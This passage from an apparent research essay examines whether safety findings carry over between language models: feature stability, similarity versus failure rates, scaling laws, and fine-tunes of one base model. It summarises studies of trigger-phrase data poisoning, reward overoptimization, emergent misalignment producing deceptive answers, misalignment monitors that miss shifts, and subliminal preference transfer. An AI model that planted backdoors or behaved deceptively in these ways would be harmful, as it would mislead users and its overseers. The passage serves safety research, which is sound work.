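Each comparison kept the language model the same, so all of this variation comes from the measuring tool. As with circuits, researchers who ran the tool separately on two language models could not tell how much of a mismatch came from the models. McCann avoided this problem by applying one autoencoder to several models. Mahner and colleagues mention another option, which is to train a single autoencoder on several models at once.

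Other studies have found more overlap. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which over 90% of features matched. That work used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder, and their own tests confirm that both choices increase the overlap. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable features carried most of the information that the model needed to predict the next token, and removing them damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

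Together, the unstable features occupied a region of the space that recurred from run to run, so they were not simply noise. Different features can span the same region, just as different axes can describe the same plane. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that features from autoencoders often agree more closely between vision and language models than the original activity does. So models may share the spaces that features occupy even where the individual features depend on the run.

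Individual features still matter for safety. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. If a feature involved in lying turns up in only 5% of runs, the probability that nine runs all miss it is 0.95⁹, or 63%. The small average effect of unstable features is not very reassuring either, because a feature that causes harm on one prompt in ten thousand would barely affect the average prediction error.

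### Identical scores, different failure rates

A high similarity score between two models would help carry a bound from one to the other if it limited d, the difference between their failure rates. Encouragingly, Huh and colleagues found that language models that were more similar to a vision model also did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, show that similarity and performance can come apart. They trained identical small networks on separate, noisy samples from the same source and measured how similar the resulting representations were. For the simplest network they derived a formula. If there are α training examples for each input dimension, with α above 1, and S is the ratio of signal to noise, the correlation between two networks' representations is

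ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)).

With α = 2, the correlation is 0.50 when S is 1 and 0.83 when S is 5, yet the networks' average error on new data is the same. When there were far fewer examples than dimensions, the networks that resembled each other more had larger errors. Umar and Laio found similar patterns in small non-linear networks. These results concern average error in networks much simpler than a language model. They show that a group of similar networks need not predict well, but they leave open whether two similar networks must fail equally often.

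Two models can have the same internal representation and still fail at different rates. Suppose that models A and B both calculate a score for how much a harmful request looks like harmless fiction, and comply if the score passes a threshold. They give every request the same score, and over all harmful requests the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any measure that compares these scores will find no difference between the models. But A's threshold is 3.09 and B's is 1.645, so A fails on 0.1% of requests and B on 5%. In a test with 3,000 requests, A would fail about 3 times on average and B about 150 times. The difference d is 4.9 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the readout, the later part of the model that turns the representation into a decision.

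Two models with the same threshold can still fail at different rates. If both thresholds are 3.09 but B's scores are all 0.5 higher than A's, B fails on 0.48% of requests, nearly five times as often as A. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the distances between requests, so the models would still be identical under a measure based on distances.

Low similarity does not prove that d is large, either. Shi and colleagues point out that a model's readout can undo a stretching of its representation. If a network multiplies one of its internal numbers by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the outputs stay the same, but many inputs may have new neighbours in the representation.

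Similarity scores are also averages, while safety failures are often rare. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated many models' representations into one shared space and measured their agreement on each input separately. The models agreed least on ambiguous, cluttered or unusual pictures, and largely the same pictures caused disagreement in very different groups of models. Suppose two language models' representations and behavior agree completely on 99% of requests and not at all on the other 1%. Their average agreement is 0.99, but their failure rates could still differ by one percentage point, ten times A's failure rate in the example.

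### What evidence would limit the difference

Inferring a limit on d from similar representations requires showing that both models use the representation in the same way. Model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe, is one way to study this. Researchers run an input through the early layers of model A, then through a small connecting layer, and finally through the later layers of model B. If the combined model works well, B's readout can use A's representation.

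Researchers normally train the connecting layer, which could hide a difference between the models' thresholds. In the example with two thresholds, a connecting layer that subtracts 1.445 from every score would make the combined model fail on 0.1% of requests, as A does, although B fails on 5%. If the connecting layer changed nothing, the combined model would fail on 5% and reveal B's lower threshold. A useful stitching test would therefore keep the connecting layer fixed, or at least not train it on harmful requests, and would count failures instead of measuring average performance. A shared readout is most plausible in models fine-tuned from the same base model, because they start with the same later layers.

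A causal test in both models would give more direct evidence. Researchers would raise or lower the internal score by known amounts, leave other activity unchanged, and record the score at which each model switches from refusing to complying. Setting the score to 2 would make B comply and A refuse. They would have to calibrate the change separately for each model, since McCann found that the same steering direction can have up to ten times as much effect in another seed.

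Suppose such tests show that a third model, C, has a threshold within 0.1 of A's 3.09, and that its scores have the same distribution as A's. C's threshold is then at least 2.99, so its failure rate is at most 0.14% and d is at most 0.04 percentage points. If C's average score could also be 0.1 higher than A's, the limit on its failure rate rises to 0.19%. Both limits are tight enough to be useful, but they depend on this score being the only cause of failure and on the scores remaining normally distributed more than three standard deviations from the mean, where an ordinary sample contains very few requests.

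Anyone who can run these tests on C can also measure its failure rate directly, so the indirect approach is attractive mainly when failures are too rare to count. By the rule of three, showing directly that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 requests without a failure. A causal test could use far fewer requests, but its result would depend even more on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

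## Scaling laws as constants shared by many models

Unlike the comparisons of circuits and representations, research on prediction error has yielded a formula for converting a value measured on one model into the value for another. This formula is called a scaling law. Its constants are the closest thing AI has to the constants in tests of gravity, because results from many different models all help to measure them.

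### From small models to a large one

A language model's prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.53), or 8%, and a loss of 1.96 to 14%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to their final losses:

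L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would still have, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

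Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of these models, whose sizes and losses they read off a published chart. They estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, these constants give:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
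| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

The loss differs in each row, but the five constants are the same. A developer can therefore estimate the constants from small models and calculate the loss of a 100-billion-parameter model before training it. The massive-graviton theory offered the same advantage because a formula linked the different deviations in 18 mergers to one wavelength.

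### How far the constants have moved

The law also gives the best model size for a given compute budget. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with C fixed, a larger model trains on less data. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)).

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put this exponent at about 0.73, which means spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways. Two gave roughly 0.5, which implies that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The third, fitting the formula for L, gave 0.454. Besiroglu and colleagues refit the same formula and got 0.513, with a standard error of 0.02.

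| Exponent | Growth in best size, 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 5.4 | 29 | 155 |
| 0.454 (Hoffmann and colleagues, third method) | 2.8 | 8.1 | 23 |
| 0.513 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |

Suppose the best model for some compute budget has 1 billion parameters. With a thousand times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent gives a best size of 155 billion, and the refit gives 35 billion. Part of the disagreement may arise because Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, according to work cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

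The two fits of Hoffmann and colleagues' data also give different optimal model sizes. At the compute budget of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they went on to train, their own constants give an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, the ratio they actually used. For a fixed budget, the best size is proportional to one over the square root of this ratio, so it is √(70/20), or 1.9, times as large under the refit, at 70 billion parameters instead of about 37 billion. Yet under the refitted law, the smaller model's loss would be less than 0.005 higher. Because the loss changes so little near the optimum, a forecast of it can be accurate even if the calculated best size is badly wrong.

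Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The fitting program stopped too early, both in the original fit and in the repeated fits used to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. Anyone who used the interval as a bound would have given the wrong error rate for it.

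Such a mistake may not show up in small models. For the 1-billion-parameter model in the first table, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53. For the 100-billion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give 1.90 and the refit gives 1.96. Most of this gap comes from E, which rose from 1.69 to 1.82 in the refit, a change of about four standard errors.

The formula may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tests it on Farseer, another family of language models, where it accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the data, but its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside. A newer formula roughly halves the error inside the range but is only slightly better far outside it (2.32 compared with 2.46, on the same scale). *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices about the formula, the training set-up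 and the fitting method can change the conclusions significantly, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, however, perturbs Hoffmann and colleagues' methods and results and finds that the practical advice holds up.

### Exponents shared by different materials

Physicists know of constants that very different materials share. Below a certain critical temperature, a liquid and its vapour have different densities. As the temperature rises towards the critical point, the difference shrinks in proportion to

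(1 − T/T_c)^0.326,

where T is the temperature and T_c the critical temperature, both measured from absolute zero. T_c is 31°C for carbon dioxide and 374°C for water, and the constant in front of the formula also differs, but the exponent is the same. Certain magnets lose their magnetisation with this exponent too. Near the critical point, fluctuations spread over distances much larger than an atom, so most atomic details stop mattering. What matters is the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system. Physicists call this universality, and systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction belong to a different class, with an exponent of about 0.37.

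The exponent alone is enough to predict that moving ten times closer to the critical temperature reduces the density difference by a factor of 2.1. Predicting the density difference itself also requires measuring the constant in front for each fluid.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that current language models form such a class. They attribute the loss above the floor to three causes. First, training is unfinished. This part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, because the learning signal fades as the model's predictions become more confident. Second, the model has to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes interference proportional to 1/width. Third, the layers correct similar errors and average them out, which gives a term proportional to 1/depth.

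The exponent for model size follows from the last two causes. A network of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N is proportional to m³, so 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3). The amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, so its exponent is also 1/3. With a = b = 1/3, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6). A thousand times more compute would reduce this excess loss by a factor of 3.2.

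Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates of a and b fit this theory fairly well, at 0.7 and 1.6 standard errors above 1/3. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They also treated the coefficients from eight Pythia models as eight measurements of "a universal constant", much as physicists combine measurements of gamma. But all eight models had the same training data, optimizer and batch size, so their agreement doesn't show that the coefficient would stay the same if any of these changed. When fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' data, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and left out models with too little training, which clearly did not follow the law.

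Even if the exponents are universal, the coefficients in front of them depend on data and architecture, so they need to be measured again for each new model, as with fluids. Liu and Gore found different coefficients in three model families, although the differences were modest compared with the uncertainties. Small differences can matter because the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of a ratio of coefficients. If that ratio is off by 10%, the recommended number is off by 33%.

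### Training curves that coincide

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, looked for universality across the whole of training. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and small generated images, giving each the best amount of training for its size. They then subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, divided the result by its value at the end of the run, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes almost exactly coincided, which physicists call a scaling collapse.

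The scaling law explains why. At the best training length, the data term is a fixed multiple k of the size term, where k = a/b. After a fraction x of the training, the loss above the floor, relative to its final value, is therefore

(k·x^(−b) + 1)/(k + 1).

The formula does not depend on model size. With a = b = 1/3, the ratio of the current loss above the floor to the final loss above the floor is 1.5 when a model is an eighth of the way through training. If its loss is then 0.30 above the floor, it should finish 0.20 above. The formula applies when the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, is constant. Other learning-rate schedules produced other shared curves.

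The loss curves collapsed onto one another more tightly when the learning rate fell to zero at the end of training. For up to the last half of the run, the difference between models' curves was smaller than the variation in one model's loss between random seeds. Part of this agreement comes from dividing each curve by its own final loss, which forces all the curves to meet at the end. The collapse therefore shows that the models' losses fall in the same way, but it doesn't show what final loss each model reaches.

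The collapse can also expose mistakes in scaling. Qiu and colleagues found that the best amount of data for the chess models grew as N^1.02. When they used N^1.2 instead, the curves separated. When they kept the learning rate the same for all widths in a simpler type of network, the smaller networks finished with almost the same losses as before, but their curves no longer matched. Comparing whole curves therefore tested the scaling recipe more strictly than comparing final losses. The comparison worked for related models of modest size, but a newly designed model could follow a different curve.

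### What changes an exponent

The optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into changes of the parameters, can change a scaling law's exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared five optimizers on a simplified learning problem with six kinds of data. The optimizers that rescale their steps differently in different directions consistently gave larger exponents, so error fell faster with size. They leave open whether this holds for large language models, and mention recent evidence that the advantage may weaken with scale. Liu and Gore cite work in which Muon, a newer optimizer, sped up language-model training by a constant factor, but the exponent stayed similar.

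*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can also depend on how researchers process the data, and on whether the network learns new features or mostly reweights those it had at the start. Many theorists think exponents come from the data, since models learn common patterns early and rare ones late. One such theory predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. Liu and Gore accept that this prediction matches early training but argue that the exponent later rises to about 1/3. In a forecast, a hundred times more data halves the data term if the exponent is 0.15, but divides it by 4.6 if the exponent is 1/3.

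Liu and Gore predict that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, will have the same exponents but different coefficients. If they are right, a developer who adopts this design would have to measure the coefficients again.

### Does any safety quantity follow such a law?

A precise law for average loss does not bound rare failures, so a safety quantity needs its own law. If a model's loss rises by 1 on one text in 10,000, its average loss rises by only 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the smallest difference Besiroglu and colleagues could read from the chart.

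Data poisoning provides one of the best candidates for a constant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If the required share of the data had been constant instead, the largest models would have needed over 5,000. But this constant is a number of documents that is enough for one kind of attack, while a safety bound would need a number that is reliably too few, for other kinds of attack as well.

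There is also a formula for what happens when developers optimise a model too hard for an imperfect measure of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a reward model, a network that scores replies, choose the best of n replies. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. If d measures how far this selection moves the replies from the original model's, the true quality followed

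R = d(p − qd).

Quality rises until d = p/(2q) and then falls. The coefficients p and q changed smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so small models could help predict where quality would peak for a larger one. This law describes a safety-relevant quantity, but that quantity is again an average.

For other behaviours, the trend reverses as models grow. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, using models trained with five times as much compute as those in the earlier tests. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then rose. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further decline on those six.

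Models that differ only in their seed can also fail at very different rates. The three seeds of the Turkish model ufakzeka-1 failed 6%, 18% and 36% of the trials on one check. Any formula based on N and D alone predicts the same rate for all three, and even the best single prediction, 21%, misses two of the observed rates by 15 points. Sampling error explains some of this, but the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest rates are about 1–17% and 23–51%, so a single prediction must still miss one of the true rates by about 3 points or more. The allowance for such misses counts twice in d, so it adds at least 6 points here, which would make a limit of 0.1% measured on one seed useless for another.

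### A trend that missed the next model

Some forecasts relate a model's score to its release date instead of its size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of ability into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one Epoch analysis and 153.1 in a later one.

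Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that had set records since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year. It predicts a score of 168 for a model released in the second week of November 2026, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174 that accounts for how much individual models vary around the line.

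The arrival of reasoning models shows how such a forecast can miss. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year and predicts about 134 for December 2024, with a 90% interval from 129 to 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that month, scored 142.7. The interval reflected how much the older models had varied around their trend and did not account for a new way of training. Epoch also fitted the line later, using data that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster progress to reasoning models but cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

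## Fine-tuned models that share a base model

A scaling law relates models by their size and training data, regardless of where their parameters came from. But many models in use are fine-tunes of a known base model. Because a fine-tune starts from its base's parameters, it should resemble the base and other fine-tunes of that base more than it resembles a model trained from scratch. Biologists rely on a similar relatedness when they test a substance on rats to predict its effects on people.

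### Rats, mice and people

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel examines when such inferences are justified. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews the book with research on language models in mind. The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over to a related species unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out that, oddly, this policy makes the inference easier to justify when researchers know less about the two species, because they then know of fewer differences.

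A more careful researcher would first show that the relevant mechanisms are the same in rats and people. But that seems to require already knowing how the substance works in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages at which the two species are likely to differ in a way that matters. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but this could have another cause, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers looked at metabolism, which often determines whether a compound causes cancer. All three species process aflatoxins similarly in the first phase, but in the second, mice detoxify them extremely well, while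 rats and humans do not. The rat was therefore the better guide to the effect in humans, and researchers could establish this without following the whole process in humans.

Rats and mice are much more closely related to each other than to humans, so relying on common descent alone would have been misleading here. The rat results also did not show how large the effect would be in humans. Aflatoxins attached to DNA less in rats than in human cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit on the effect in people, and a safety bound needs an upper limit.

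Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system that a generalisation describes. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, which at first made the villagers better off. But landowners then needed to harvest quickly and hired machines instead of labourers, so poorer villagers lost wages. Fine-tuning is also an intervention, so a failure rate measured correctly on the base model can be wrong once someone trains the model further.

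### How far safety scores move

Kathleen Fraser and colleagues measured such changes in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of general questions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no questions about safety. The team then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled. All four combinations became substantially more harmful than their base models.

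The widest gap between seeds, from 0.73 to 0.82, was for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes through the data. Random variation in the replies gives each score a standard error of at most 2 percentage points, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the widest of many gaps is always partly luck. So d is probably several points even between these two fine-tunes.

When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness rose much less. This suggests that the new content causes most of the increase, rather than the process of fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI adds safety measures of its own. So even the direction of the change did not carry over from the open models.

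The same group, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), tested more combinations in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuning four base models on five datasets with four settings each. Safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

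Some of the measured changes were errors by the grader. Models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard, the model that graded the replies, labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe. Any bound that relies on a grader depends on the grader's error rate, which may also change when the model being graded is fine-tuned.

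*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also found that, among fine-tunes of four base models, some became safer, some became less safe and the rest stayed the same. The effect seemed to depend on the base model, since fine-tunes of Gemma became less safe in all 11 hazard categories, while those of Llama were the most stable. But only one of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant.

The strongest evidence that a shared base helps a bound carry over comes from Chang and colleagues' study of 150 models. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and recorded how often each resulting model failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial requests. The correlation between two models' failure rates across requests was 0.984 when they shared a base, 0.811 when their bases were trained separately on the same data, and 0.779 when their bases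 were trained on different data. So the requests on which a model fails depend mostly on its base.

The overall failure rate is less predictable, because two models' results can be highly correlated even when one model fails more often. Chang and colleagues attribute 19% of the variation in that rate to the seed of the safety training. Combined with their other figures, this implies a spread of roughly 2 percentage points among models from one base. By the formula for two draws from one population, d is then about 5 percentage points. That would be far larger than a limit of 0.1%, and training on a customer's new data changes a model much more than a new seed does.

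### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which narrow training causes broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports it in reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

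How much fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns a model depends on the base model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares fine-tunes on insecure code with fine-tunes on secure code for 12 open models, nearly all with two seeds. Two models became clearly more misaligned with both seeds, three did with only one seed, and the other seven showed no reliable increase. Someone who tested one of those three models with a single seed could have concluded either that it became more misaligned or that it didn't.

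The effect also depends on the form of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent fix whose effect turned out to depend largely on the length of the training answers. Work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the measured rate of misalignment also changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

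### One direction, several fine-tunes

Although the rates are unstable, fine-tunes of one base may still become misaligned in the same way internally. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 on models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each fine-tune, they averaged a layer's activity over misaligned answers and subtracted its average over aligned ones:

v = mean(misaligned) − mean(aligned)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of the layer's activity. Li and colleagues report that the directions from fine-tunes on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Two random directions in 5,000 dimensions would almost always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. Soligo's team also used the direction from one fine-tune to suppress misalignment in others. They did not need to rotate anything first because fine-tunes of one base model start with the same directions, whereas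 McCann had to do so for networks trained from different seeds.

Li and colleagues confirmed this similarity for datasets in a similar format, but found that it breaks down for others:

| Base model | Datasets of the two fine-tunes | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
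| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A monitor that reads activity along the direction found in the medical fine-tune of Olmo would register 77% of a shift that the financial fine-tune makes along its own direction. For the fine-tune on insecure code, it would register −4%, so it would miss the problem.

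A remedy derived from one fine-tuned model can also fail on another, even when both share a base model. The medical fine-tune of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activity reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from Olmo's insecure-code fine-tune instead raised it to 15.28%.

The attention heads involved in misalignment can also be the same across fine-tunes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tune, they transplanted the output of each of 368 heads into the base model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the base model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the rankings were random and unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001.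 By contrast, when Trott compared models trained from different seeds, the head that attends to the previous word was in different layers.

They then replaced the output of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base model's output and counted misaligned answers:

| Fine-tune | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
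| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement removed about 75% of the misaligned answers from the financial fine-tune but only 41% from the medical one. The location of the heads carried over better than the size of their effect. These rates come from only nine prompts with 16 answers each. All three datasets consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found agreement.

None of this shows that different base models share a direction. Syed (2026) tested that possibility in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. Syed counted how many of 115 answers to ordinary questions contained code or insecure programming patterns. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by between 21 and 51. Subtracting random directions of the same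 size had almost no effect, except in Gemma, where the result was borderline.

Syed then used a fitted linear map to translate each model's direction into the other models' spaces. In 6 of 12 pairs, the translated direction removed between 13 and 46 of the answers, but random or perpendicular directions worked about as well. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that two bases share a direction, since it would probably have appeared even if they did not.

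Models fine-tuned from different bases resemble each other more loosely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. This is universality only in the weaker sense that the same kind of feature recurs.

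When models share a base, some of their common structure seems to come from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts this structure before any misaligned fine-tune exists. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that activity in the original model can help predict how aligned a fine-tune's answers to particular questions will be. Li and colleagues found that the closer a question was to the training data in the base model's representation, the more harmful the fine-tune's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. But the distances can be measured before fine-tuning, so the method partly escapes the extrapolator's circle.

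### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect of sharing a base model. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but after this training it often named the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They found it when the teacher and student had the same base model, but not when their base models differed.

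Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose fine-tuning turns the base into the teacher by changing its parameters by a small amount Δ. For some input, let the matrix J describe how much each output of the base changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about JΔ. If a student with the same base takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by

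s = ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is, the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, but never moves away. The argument needs the same J and the same starting parameters for both models. With a different base there is no such guarantee, and with a different architecture the two lists of parameters can't even be compared entry by entry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which a student can trace the altered numbers back to the preference only if it shares the internal structure that turned the preference into numbers.

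Several later experiments support the findings of Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between an OLMo and a Qwen model, in both directions. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and most of the preferences fell. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern for skills. A Qwen teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers made a student with the same base model better at counting letters. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

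But the boundary is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers from a teacher with an added preference for an animal, and compared them with control students whose teacher had no added preference. They counted the students that were more likely than any control to name the animal, and measured how large the increase was among those students.

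| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

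Even the smallest of these shares was well above chance. The effect is usually far weaker without a shared base. But among Pythia models that shared neither initial parameters nor data order, the largest increase in a student was 61 points, so a developer who assumed that nothing passes between lineages would have been badly wrong about that student.

Sharing a base model matters even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. In those experiments, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The students picked up much of the preference from the probabilities of animal names, which they received even though no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues hid those names in a related experiment, some transfer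 remained between copies of one model, but almost none passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Ordinary prose can also pass a preference between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree with researchers who attribute this to faint traces of the preference that a reader can often detect.

A lineage is therefore a natural scope for results that depend on a model's particular parameters. Training on numbers that mean nothing to a reader can change a student's preference because the student's parameters respond to them much as the teacher's did. But the scope can be narrower than the lineage. Tang and colleagues found transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply later in training, so two checkpoints of one run may react very differently to the same data.

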